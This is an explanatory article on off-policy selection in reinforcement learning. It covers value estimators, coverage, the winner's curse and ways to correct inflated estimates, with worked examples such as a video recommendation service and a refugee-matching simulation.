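# Off-policy selection: choosing a policy to deploy from offline estimates, and lower-quantile ranking as a safety criterion

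## Candidate policies, logged data and estimated values

Off-policy selection means choosing which of several decision policies to deploy, using data that some other policy produced. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and it arises in medicine, robotics, education and online services. Organisations in these fields hold large records of past decisions and can train new policies from them fairly easily, but they cannot deploy every policy just to find out how good it is. The usual procedure estimates from the records how well each candidate would have done on average and picks the one with the highest estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, and an average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Some methods therefore rank candidates by a more cautious number, such as a lower confidence bound on the average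 result, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimate, or a low quantile of the results of single episodes, which reflects how badly individual episodes can turn out.

### The setting

As an example, a video service recommends one title to each subscriber every evening. The state $s_t$ is the service's record of the subscriber on evening $t$, the action $a_t$ is the title it recommends, and the reward $r_t$ is the number of hours the subscriber then watches. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. One subscriber's month is an episode of $T = 30$ evenings, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many applications multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Later rewards count for less when $\gamma < 1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the total hours watched in the month.

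The policy value is the expected return if the service deployed the policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The expectation is taken over the subscribers who turn up, the policy's random choices and the subscribers' responses. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the policy that was running when the service collected its log. The log consists of $n$ episodes, each a list of states, actions and rewards. Ideally it also includes the probability with which $\pi_b$ chose each action, but often it does not. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) points out that these probabilities may be impossible to log when the behaviour policy mixes learned models with hard-coded business rules. The analyst then has to estimate them.

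Candidate policies usually come from training the same kind of system many times. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each of their simulated control tasks, varying the learning algorithm, network size, learning rate and length of training. The quality of the policies depended heavily on these settings, which makes it necessary to choose among them.

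Testing every candidate live is rarely practical. Suppose monthly viewing varies between subscribers with a standard deviation of 4 hours, and the service wants to estimate each candidate's average with a standard error of 0.1 hours. It then needs 1,600 subscriber-months per candidate, or about 410,000 for 256 candidates. Most of those subscribers would spend the month with a policy that the service will never use, and some policies may be bad enough to drive them away. More generally, Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running a policy can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. The alternative is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's value from data logged under another policy. All candidates normally share one historical log. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026)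 had to restore this condition in its own tests, because giving each candidate a different log mixes the effect of the policy with the effect of its data.

### The standard estimators

The plain average of the logged returns estimates the value of $\pi_b$, not the value of a candidate policy. An estimator can correct for this difference by learning a model of future rewards, reweighting the logged episodes, or both.

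Fitted Q evaluation learns a model. Its object is the function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onwards if the service takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, reduced the problem to a series of ordinary regressions. The procedure starts from an arbitrary function $Q_0$. In round $k$ it takes every logged step, from state $s$ by action $a$ to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, and computes the target

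$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_{k-1}(s', a').$$

It then fits $Q_k$ to predict $y$ from $s$ and $a$, and repeats. The candidate enters only through the sum: the log supplies the immediate reward, and the candidate's own probabilities determine how the episode continues. (Le and colleagues wrote the method for costs and for policies that do not randomise; *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) has the equivalent for rewards and random choices.) After the last round, an average over the logged first states gives the estimate:

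$$\hat J_{\text{FQE}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_0^{(i)})\,\hat Q(s_0^{(i)}, a).$$

*SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), a software library for this kind of work, calls it the "direct method". It has low variance, even over long episodes, and needs no behaviour probabilities. However, its estimates can be biased, because the regression may be unable to represent the true function or may have to extrapolate to actions the log hardly contains. Jiang and Li note that the size of the resulting error is hard to determine from the data. The error can be severe. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) scored 20 policies on each of 32 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.01 between the fitted and actual returns, which rose to 0.37 with an added penalty on overestimation. The method is also slow, since each candidate needs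 its own series of regressions. In the healthcare experiments in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021), evaluating a policy this way took more computation than learning it.

Importance sampling leaves the rewards as they are and changes how much each episode counts. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses follow the same law whichever policy is running, so they cancel when one divides the episode's probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_b$. What is left is the importance weight

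$$w_{0:T-1} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate per trajectory (that is, per whole episode) is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^{(i)}_{0:T-1} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r^{(i)}_t.$$

Ordinary importance sampling weights each logged episode by how often the candidate would produce it relative to the behaviour policy, so an episode that the candidate would produce three times as often counts three times. The estimate is unbiased and needs no model of the environment, provided that the behaviour probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy could have taken any action the candidate might take. However, it has high variance, because each weight is a product of many ratios and is almost always close to zero but occasionally very large.

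*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small example. An operator decides in each of four periods whether to keep or replace an engine. The behaviour policy tosses a fair coin and the candidate follows a fixed rule, so every logged decision that agrees with the rule has ratio 2 and every other decision has ratio 0. Only one of the twelve logged episodes agrees with the rule throughout. Its weight is 16 and the other eleven have weight 0, so the estimate is $16 \times 2.224 / 12 = 2.97$, against a true value of 2.05. The variance of the weight is 3 over two periods and 1,023 over ten. Over the thirty evenings of the video service, the same calculation gives a variance of more than a billion.

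Importance sampling per decision removes part of this noise. Tuesday's viewing cannot depend on Wednesday's recommendation, so the reward at step $t$ needs only the ratios up to step $t$:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r^{(i)}_t\, w^{(i)}_{0:t}\right).$$

The estimator stays unbiased and usually has lower variance, since episodes that follow the candidate for a while contribute their early rewards. In the engine log it gives 1.84. Late rewards are still weighted by long products, so the variance again becomes unmanageable over long episodes.

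Self-normalised estimators divide by the total weight that happened to occur instead of by $n$:

$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_{i} w^{(i)}_{0:t}\, r^{(i)}_t}{\sum_{i} w^{(i)}_{0:t}}.$$

For each step, this is a weighted average of observed rewards, so a single huge weight can no longer push the estimate outside their range. The estimate is biased in finite samples, but the bias vanishes as the log grows. The bias is obvious when there is very little usable data. In the engine log, normalising whole-episode weights gives 2.22, the return of the one surviving episode. Over ten periods, 21 of Rawat's 40 simulated logs contained no episode that followed the candidate to the end, so the estimator was undefined for those logs. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that for one-step problems,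 such as single recommendations, another correction does at least as well in large samples. This correction subtracts a well-chosen constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards.

The doubly robust estimator combines weights with a fitted model. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio at step $t$ alone and $\hat V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$ for the model's prediction in state $s$. Working backwards through an episode from $v_T = 0$, one computes

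$$v_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\right),$$

and the estimate is the average of $v_0$ over the log. Each step begins with the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the amount by which the logged outcome differed from it. If the model is good, the corrections are small and even large weights do little damage. If the model is bad, the corrections remove its bias on average. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero gives back importance sampling per decision. Jiang and Li attach a condition that matters a good deal for selection: neither the candidate nor $\hat Q$ may depend on the episodes that enter the formula. A service that trained its candidates on the log has to keep part of the log aside for judging them.

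The doubly robust estimator's protection covers bias but not precision. Rawat simulated home visits to families over 16 periods, with 500 logged episodes. With a deliberately wrong value model, the direct method had a bias of 0.38, while the doubly robust estimate's bias was indistinguishable from zero. With a correct model and wrong behaviour probabilities, the doubly robust estimate was again centred roughly on the truth, but its typical error rose from 0.76 to 6.4. With 2,000 episodes and everything specified correctly, the typical errors were 1.56 for per-trajectory importance sampling, 0.60 for per-decision importance sampling, 0.46 for self-normalised weights, 0.37 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.11 for the direct method. The direct method had the lowest error because the environment has only five states, which a simple table can represent exactly, and few real applications are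 that simple.

### Coverage

All of these methods depend on coverage, the degree to which the log contains the situations and actions that a candidate would produce. For example, suppose the service chooses one of two titles to show each subscriber for a single evening. Subscribers watch the familiar title for 0.4 hours on average and the new one for 0.8, so a candidate that always shows the new title has value 0.8. If the behaviour policy showed each title half the time, a log of 1,000 evenings contains about 500 with the new title, each with weight 2, and the importance sampling estimate has a standard error of about 0.025 (leaving aside variation in viewing itself). If the behaviour policy showed the new title only 1% of the time, the log contains about ten such evenings, each with weight 100, and the standard error is ten times as large.

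A candidate that shows each title half the time has a true value of 0.6. If the behaviour policy never shows the new title, every logged evening shows the familiar one and has weight 0.5, so importance sampling returns $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The self-normalised version returns 0.4. Fitted Q evaluation depends on its regression's prediction for the new title, for which it has no data. The doubly robust estimator uses the same prediction, and no logged evening can correct it. Logging more evenings under the same behaviour policy would not fix any of these estimates.

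Positivity, the formal requirement, is that $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$, in every state the candidate can reach. Rawat adds the stronger condition that, for stable estimates, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ must stay well above zero for these actions. Systems that always show their highest-scoring ranking violate even positivity. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka and Muroi (2026) report that the standard weighted estimators are severely biased on such deterministic logs, and they propose weights based on the randomness of users' clicks. A firm can also choose its behaviour policy with later evaluation in mind. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) explain that concentrating the log on high-reward actions lowers the variance of the estimates but risks missing actions that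 a candidate would take.

### Selecting by the highest estimate

Given a set $\Pi$ of candidates and an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ for each, off-policy selection in its basic form is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \hat J(\pi).$$

The selection rule can choose a good policy even when the estimates are quite inaccurate. Researchers therefore score accuracy, ordering and harm separately. They measure accuracy by the absolute or squared difference between the estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ and the true value $J(\pi)$. For ordering, they use rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the candidates in their true order and −1 when they reverse it, and regret, which is the true value of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. A choice counts as harmful if the chosen policy's true value is below a safety threshold, such as the value of the policy already in use.

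The documentation of SCOPE-RL's selection module, *scope_rl.ope.ops*, contains an example in which inaccurate value estimates still rank the policies correctly. It compares a trained bidding policy with one that bids at random, using 100 logged episodes. Per-trajectory importance sampling estimates their values at 21.4 and 0.4, with a mean squared error of 94.8. The per-decision version gives 18.0 and 7.1, with a mean squared error of 19.5. The two errors imply true values near 15 and 13. The per-trajectory estimator was therefore wrong by about 12 on the random policy, and it estimated a gap of 21 between the policies when the true gap was about 2. Both estimators nevertheless have a rank correlation of 1 and a regret of 0. This is an easy test, because a random ranking of two candidates would be correct half the time.

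Larger comparisons also show that the most accurate estimator need not rank policies best. On a suite of simulated robot and navigation tasks, Fu and colleagues found that a version of fitted Q evaluation had the smallest absolute error, while importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ordered the policies better. Errors affect the ordering only if they differ between candidates. An estimator that overestimates every policy's value by 5 has a squared error of 25 but still ranks the policies perfectly. Paine and colleagues found errors that did differ between candidates when they used the value estimates that learning algorithms produce during training. These estimates were too high on every task, especially for an algorithm that lets its policies stray far from the logged behaviour. On some tasks with a simulated humanoid body, that algorithm's policies had the highest estimates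 but performed worst.

Even a perfect ranking can lead to an unsafe choice. Suppose three candidates have true values of 6, 7 and 8 hours per subscriber, while the policy in use has a value of 10. An estimator that reads 5 too high reports 11, 12 and 13. Choosing the highest estimate selects the best candidate, with zero regret, but the service loses 2 hours per subscriber. Only an accurate absolute estimate could have prevented this. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that relative values are enough for selection, but deployment may still require an absolute measure of cost and danger. The ranking also doesn't have to use average return. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) treats the ranking score as part of the problem statement and suggests scores based on the worst returns for safety-critical uses.

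### A running example

The following invented example compares the selection rules. The video service has three candidate policies and a baseline policy that a candidate must match or beat. The baseline is also the behaviour policy. Its value is 10 hours a month, and the log contains enough of its episodes to treat this figure as exact.

| Policy | Estimated value | Standard error | Returns of single episodes |
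|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | close to 0 | 9 or 11, equally likely |
| A | 12.0 | 2.0 | 13.5 in 85% of episodes, 3.5 in 15% |
| B | 11.5 | 0.3 | 14 in 80% of episodes, 1.5 in 20% |
| C | 10.8 | 0.05 | 10 or 11.6, equally likely |

The returns in the last column are estimated from the same log, and their weighted average for each policy equals its estimated value. For A, this is $0.85 \times 13.5 + 0.15 \times 3.5 = 12.0$.

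The last two columns describe different kinds of uncertainty. The standard error measures how far the estimate of the average would typically move if the service collected its log again, and it shrinks as the log grows. The returns show how subscribers' months differ under the same policy, and more data will not reduce those differences. B has the widest spread of returns, with a standard deviation of 5.0 hours against 3.6 for A, yet its average is known far more precisely because the log holds plenty of evidence about what B would do and very little about A. A live trial of A on three subscribers would estimate its average about as precisely as the entire log does, while a trial of B would need about 280.

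Selecting the policy with the highest estimate uses only the second column. This ranks A first at 12.0, B second at 11.5 and C third at 10.8, so the service deploys A, expecting two extra hours per subscriber each month.

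## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The video service should expect policy A to deliver less than its estimate of 12.0 hours per subscriber, even if the estimator is unbiased for every candidate. Choosing the highest estimate favours both good policies and policies whose estimates are too high because of chance errors in the log. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the resulting upward bias the optimiser's curse in 2006, and much of the later literature calls it the winner's curse.

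### The proof

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with two inequalities. Hold the candidates and their true values fixed, and suppose that each estimate is unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat J(\pi)] = J(\pi)$ for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $\pi^*$ the candidate with the highest true value. Then

$$\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*).$$

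The left-hand inequality holds because $\pi^*$ is at least as good as $\hat\pi$, and the right-hand one because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. Now average over all the logs that the service might have collected. The best candidate $\pi^*$ is the same whichever log turns up, so the last expression averages zero, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\right] \ge 0.$$

The bias is strictly positive as soon as there is any chance that another candidate gets a higher estimate than $\pi^*$.

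The chosen policy's estimate can be biased even when every candidate's estimate is unbiased, because the choice $\hat\pi$ depends on the log. A's errors average out over all possible logs, but A wins mainly in the logs where its error is positive. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or to have a particular size or distribution. The result is about the average over logs, so the winning estimate may still be too low in any particular log.

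The same bias arises when evaluating a single policy if the estimates feed into a further optimisation. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (Guo, Jordan and Zhou, 2022) gives the example of a ride-hailing firm that offers price incentives and then matches drivers to riders at the lowest total cost. Even if the estimate of each cost is unbiased, the minimum total computed from those estimates is a biased estimate of what the firm will pay.

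### How large the excess is

Suppose that $m$ candidates all have the same true value and that their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $\sigma$. The chance that all $m$ standardised errors lie below $v$ is $\Phi(v)^m$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. The expected excess of the winning estimate is therefore $\sigma e_m$, with

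$$e_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v \, m\, \Phi(v)^{m-1} \varphi(v)\, dv.$$

This gives an excess of 0.56 standard errors for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The excess grows slowly, and ten candidates already produce nearly half as much as 1,000. If the service's standard error were 0.5 hours, the highest estimate among 100 equally good candidates would be about 1.25 hours too high.

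Off-policy estimates are rarely independent, since all candidates share one log, and the correlation between their errors affects how far the highest estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's average excess is half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, the average excess is zero. If they always disagree, one estimate is always too high, and the winner's excess is the full amount. If the errors are normal and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the average excess is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be with independent errors, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Candidates that act alike put similar weights on the same episodes and have strongly correlated errors,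 so their highest estimate tends to be less inflated than that of a more varied set.

### An inflated estimate and a wrong choice

A policy with an inflated estimate can still be a good choice. If all candidates are equally good, the winner's estimate is at its most misleading, but the service loses nothing by deploying the winner. In a 2007 *Correction to* their paper, Smith and Winkler recomputed their results for three candidates as the gap between true values grows. A simulation error had made the original figures too low, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a gap of one standard error. The table shows the corrected results and adds the expected regret, calculated from the same set-up. All quantities except the probability are in standard errors.

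| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected excess of the winning estimate | Probability of choosing the best | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The excess falls steadily as the candidates' true values move apart. Regret rises and then falls, because picking the wrong candidate loses no value when the true values are equal and hardly ever happens when they are far apart.

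Can the service do better than picking the maximum? That depends on whether the estimates are equally precise. Suppose that before seeing the log it regards the candidates as comparable, with true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Given an estimate with standard error $\sigma$, the best guess of the true value is the posterior mean

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\left(\hat J(\pi) - \mu\right).$$

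The formula pulls every estimate towards $\mu$. If all the standard errors are equal, every estimate moves by the same proportion, so the order does not change. The policy with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but its expected value is lower than the original estimate. If the standard errors differ, noisier estimates move by a larger proportion and the order can change.

In the running example, let $\mu$ be 10 hours, the value of the baseline policy, and let $\tau$ be 1 hour. A's estimate, which has a standard error of 2.0, drops from 12.0 to 10.4. B's drops from 11.5 to 11.4, and C's stays at 10.8, so the ranking changes from A, B, C to B, C, A. A would regain first place only if $\tau$ were above about 3.4 hours, which would mean that candidates commonly turn out several hours better or worse than the baseline. Smith and Winkler recommended this correction, and choosing by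 posterior means removes the curse when the prior distribution is right. Ben-Haim questions where the prior would come from in practice. A service with a record of past candidates and their live results could estimate one, but a hospital choosing its first learned treatment policy could not. Ranking by lower confidence bounds also penalises noisy estimates and doesn't require a prior.

Selecting the policy with the highest estimate favours candidates whose estimates are noisy. Suppose ten policies are all worth 10 hours, and the standard error is 0.3 for nine of the estimates and 2 for the other. The policy with the noisy estimate ranks first about 41% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten estimates were equally noisy, and when it does, its estimate is about 1.9 hours too high on average. Even if it were half an hour worse than the other nine, it would still rank first in nearly a third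 of logs. In off-policy evaluation, the noisiest estimates usually belong to the policies that differ most from the behaviour policy, so choosing the highest estimate tends to select policies about which the log has little evidence.

### Unbiased estimates that favour the worse policy

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that noise in importance sampling can also work against the candidate furthest from the behaviour policy. They call a selection method fair if it picks the best policy at least as often as any other, and they prove that importance sampling can fail this test badly.

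Their simplest case has one decision per episode. The behaviour policy takes a rare action, with reward 1, in 1% of episodes and otherwise takes a common action with reward 0.5. Its value is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$. The alternative always takes the rare action, so its value is 1. Suppose the log has ten episodes. Each one with the rare action has weight $1/0.01 = 100$ under the alternative, and every other episode has weight 0. If the rare action appears $k$ times, the estimate of the alternative's value is $100k/10 = 10k$:

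- With probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ the rare action never appears, and the estimate is 0.
- With probability 0.091 it appears once, and the estimate is 10.
- With probability 0.004 it appears more than once, and the estimate is 20 or higher.

The average of these estimates is exactly 1, as unbiasedness requires. However, in 90% of logs the service would estimate 0 for the alternative and 0.5 for the behaviour policy, so it would keep the behaviour policy, which is worth about half as much as the alternative. In the remaining logs it would correctly choose the alternative, but estimate its value to be at least ten times the true value. Averaged over all logs, the winning estimate is 1.45, which is higher than either policy's value, and the chosen policy is worth only 0.55. The optimiser's curse holds here, as proved, but all of the upward bias comes from the few logs in which the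 service chooses correctly.

Importance sampling becomes fair in this case once the log has 69 episodes. Making the action rarer widens the true gap between the policies but lowers the chance of choosing correctly. Long episodes make the problem much worse. Doroudi and colleagues calculate that importance sampling needs more than $10^{14}$ episodes to be fair if the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and the only rewarded sequence is the same action 50 times in a row.

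This can happen even when the candidates are equally far from the behaviour policy. Another example from the same paper uses a chain of ten states. Moving left earns 1 and returns to the start, while moving right earns nothing until the end of the chain, where it earns 10 each time. The behaviour policy picks a direction by coin toss, and each episode lasts 200 steps. One candidate moves left 99% of the time and the other moves right 99% of the time, so their weights have the same distribution, although the right-moving policy earns nearly nine times as much. With 1,000 logged episodes, ordinary importance sampling gives the left-moving policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and the self-normalised version does so about 95% of the time. Small rewards for moving left appear throughout the log, but coin tosses rarely produce the nine consecutive right moves that lead to the large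 reward. When they do, the rest of the episode rarely resembles what the right-moving policy would do.

Differences in episode length skew selection in a similar way. In a third simulation, half of all episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One candidate does well in the short episodes and has a value of about 1.4, and the other does well in the long ones and has a value of about 40. Their median importance sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, respectively. A long episode's weight is nearly always tiny, so the estimates reflect almost only the short episodes. This matters wherever users can leave, because a policy that drives them away produces short episodes. Doroudi and colleagues suggest estimating the value separately for each episode length and then combining the results. This restored the correct choice in the simulation, but they offer it as a heuristic without a guarantee.

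They do prove a sufficient condition for fairness. Let $w_{\max}$ be a policy's largest possible importance weight and $V_{\max}$ its largest possible return, and let returns be non-negative. Importance sampling chooses fairly between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ if

$$w_{\max}^{(1)} V_{\max}^{(1)} + w_{\max}^{(2)} V_{\max}^{(2)} \;\le\; \left|J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)\right| \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}.$$

In the case with the rare action, the left side is $100 + 1 = 101$ and the values differ by 0.495, so the condition requires about 14,400 episodes, although 69 are enough. Checking the condition also requires knowing the difference in value, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

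### Does splitting the data cure the bias?

Choosing the policy on one part of the log and estimating its value on another removes the inflation for importance sampling with correct behaviour probabilities. Once the choice is made, $\hat\pi$ is fixed with respect to the second part, so its estimate there is unbiased. Safety tests on held-out data rely on this. Splitting doesn't improve the choice itself, which is now based on less data. If the ten episodes above were split into two sets of five, the service would keep the worse policy 95% of the time, and the second set would then give a quite accurate estimate of that policy's value, about 0.5.

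The remedy fails when a fitted model supplies the estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decisions of a single step, such as which treatment to give a patient, where the direct method predicts the outcome of each action and averages the predictions for the actions a policy would take. Write $R(x,a) = \hat Q(x,a) - Q(x,a)$ for the model's error on action $a$ for a person with characteristics $x$. The expected estimate is then

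$$J(\hat\pi) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid x)\, R(x,a)\right].$$

An optimiser selects actions with high predicted outcomes, which tend to be actions where $R$ is positive. Refitting the model on a second sample removes the errors caused by noise in the first, but not any error that the same kind of model makes on every sample.

Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for such estimates and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimised a decision with it and reported the improvement. All but two used the direct method, and 35 evaluated the policy with the same fitted model that had produced it. The most common justifications were accurate prediction (25 papers) and stable results across subsamples (19). Four papers trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for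 the optimisation.

Two constructed examples show why these justifications are not enough. In the first, $a$ is a dose between 0 and 1. The benefit rises linearly to a peak $y_{\max}$ at dose 0.99, then falls steeply to zero at dose 1. The log contains unlimited data, with doses chosen uniformly at random, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin. The line has slope $0.995\,y_{\max}$ and fits very well, with a mean squared error of about $0.003\,y_{\max}^2$. But an analyst who uses it to choose the best dose will pick dose 1, where the predicted benefit is $0.995\,y_{\max}$ and the true benefit is zero. A second sample would produce the same line and appear to confirm the prediction. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, because the benefit collapses over a tiny change in dose, but they argue that real problems with many characteristics and many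 actions give an optimiser far more places where a model that fits well overall has a large local error.

A more flexible model would avoid that error, but flexible models need regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps them from fitting noise. The other example shows that regularisation can cause the same problem even when the model can represent the truth. Refugees go to city A or city B, and nearly all refugees in the log went to B. Employment depends on one characteristic $x$, with coefficient $b$, and the city makes no difference. The model includes $x$ and the product of $x$ with an indicator for city B, so the effect of $x$ can differ between cities. Since almost everyone is in B, these two variables are nearly identical in the log, and the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. Ridge regression penalises squared coefficients, so it divides $b$ equally between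 the two coefficients.

The fitted model predicts that people with negative $x$ would do better in A, because its prediction there is $bx/2$ instead of the true $bx$, which is too high by $b|x|/2$. Averaged over everyone, with $x$ following a standard normal distribution, the reported gain is $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx 0.2b$, while the true gain is zero. Ridge regression divides the coefficient the same way on a fresh sample, so splitting the log reproduces the error. The result depends on the share of refugees in A shrinking as the log grows. With a fixed share and enough data, the model would learn the two coefficients separately and the bias would vanish. The example therefore describes logs that are large enough for accurate prediction but contain little data where the new policy would act.

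### The refugee-matching simulation

Bastani and colleagues then tested the argument on a real application. Resettlement agencies in the United States assign arriving refugees to cities and record whether each refugee has work after 90 days. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and co-authors proposed assigning refugees by predicted employment. Published estimates of the gains from algorithms of this kind range from 22% to 75%.

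The simulation matches the published distributions of refugees' characteristics and of available places across 43 locations. A refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal term and a location term. Some people are easier to employ and some locations have more jobs, but no one is especially suited to any location. Since every location fills its quota under any assignment, no policy can change the expected employment rate. The researchers trained a model on 33,000 simulated refugees. They then drew 250 samples of 1,000 new refugees, used the model to optimise the assignment for each sample, and evaluated the result. The direct method gave estimated gains of around 60%.

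A penalised logistic regression, random forests designed for causal estimation, and the boosted decision trees used in the original work all produced false gains. The boosted trees were worst in the published runs, though other simulation settings made the other two worse. Evaluating each policy with models trained on resampled data, a common stability check, reduced the boosted trees' bias without removing it and left the logistic regression's bias intact. Importance sampling estimates were centred on the correct answer of zero, but with 43 locations and 1,000 people they were too scattered to refute the models' precise but wrong estimates. Bastani and colleagues regard this as the usual situation with medium-sized data.

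The simulation shows that the direct method can report gains of this size when there are none. The paper that reports it states explicitly that this doesn't show the real gains were false. In response, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the original assignments on the real records. The observed employment rate was 33.7%, and the original method had estimated a gain of 13.2 percentage points. Self-normalised importance weights gave a gain of 14.2 points (95% interval −0.4 to 28.8), and the doubly robust estimator gave 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6). A variant that estimates the weights separately for each location gave 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6). When the smallest locations were merged into one, all three intervals excluded zero.

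These results are evidence that the gain was not entirely an illusion, since estimators that correct the model's errors give similar figures. They are much weaker evidence that the original figure was not inflated, because most of the intervals include both 13 points and a gain of half that size. The two groups also disagree about what regularisation does. In Bastani and colleagues' example, it makes identical cities look different. Bansak and colleagues suggest that in their models it shrank real differences, so the predictions understated the benefit of a good match. Both can happen, and it is not possible to tell which has occurred from a model's predictive accuracy.

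### Learning and evaluating on the same log

The doubly robust estimator protects against a model's bias only if the policy did not learn from the outcomes used to evaluate it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tested this on rules that give a treatment or an offer to the highest-scoring share of a population. In eight settings with known true effects, the doubly robust estimate for a rule fitted and evaluated on the same data was always too high, by 6% to 39% of the true value. On three datasets from randomised trials, the estimate showed no material upward bias, so reusing the data does not always cause a problem.

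A common precaution is cross-fitting, which divides the data into parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model fitted on the others. Cross-fitting the outcome model alone, without changing the rule, made the error 16% to 36% larger. A customer may reach the top of the list partly because of a lucky outcome. A model fitted to that outcome predicts something close to it, so the weighted correction adds little. A model fitted on other customers predicts an ordinary outcome, so the gap between outcome and prediction still includes the luck, and the correction adds it to the estimate.

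Honest evaluation worked much better, reducing the bias by 58% to 92%. It repeatedly relearns the rule itself with part of the data held out, and scores each version only on the held-out people. It therefore estimates how well the learning procedure does on average, whereas a firm would deploy the particular rule learned from all the data. The difference was small where the benchmark measured it. Honest evaluation still removed 89% of the error in one setting and 69% in another when compared with the true value of the full-data rule. Seven of the eight settings use the same people's characteristics and differ only in their simulated outcomes, so these percentages may not hold for other populations.

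### Correcting the winner's estimate

A service that cannot spare data for a second sample can use the full log and correct the winner's confidence interval instead. The simplest correction widens every candidate's interval until there is a 95% probability that they all contain the true values. The winner's interval then has at least a 95% probability of containing its true value, whichever candidate wins. For three candidates with normal errors, a standard bound raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.39, so A's interval grows from 8.1–15.9 hours to 7.2–16.8. For 256 candidates, the multiplier is about 3.7. This makes the interval wider than necessary if most of the candidates never had a chance of winning.

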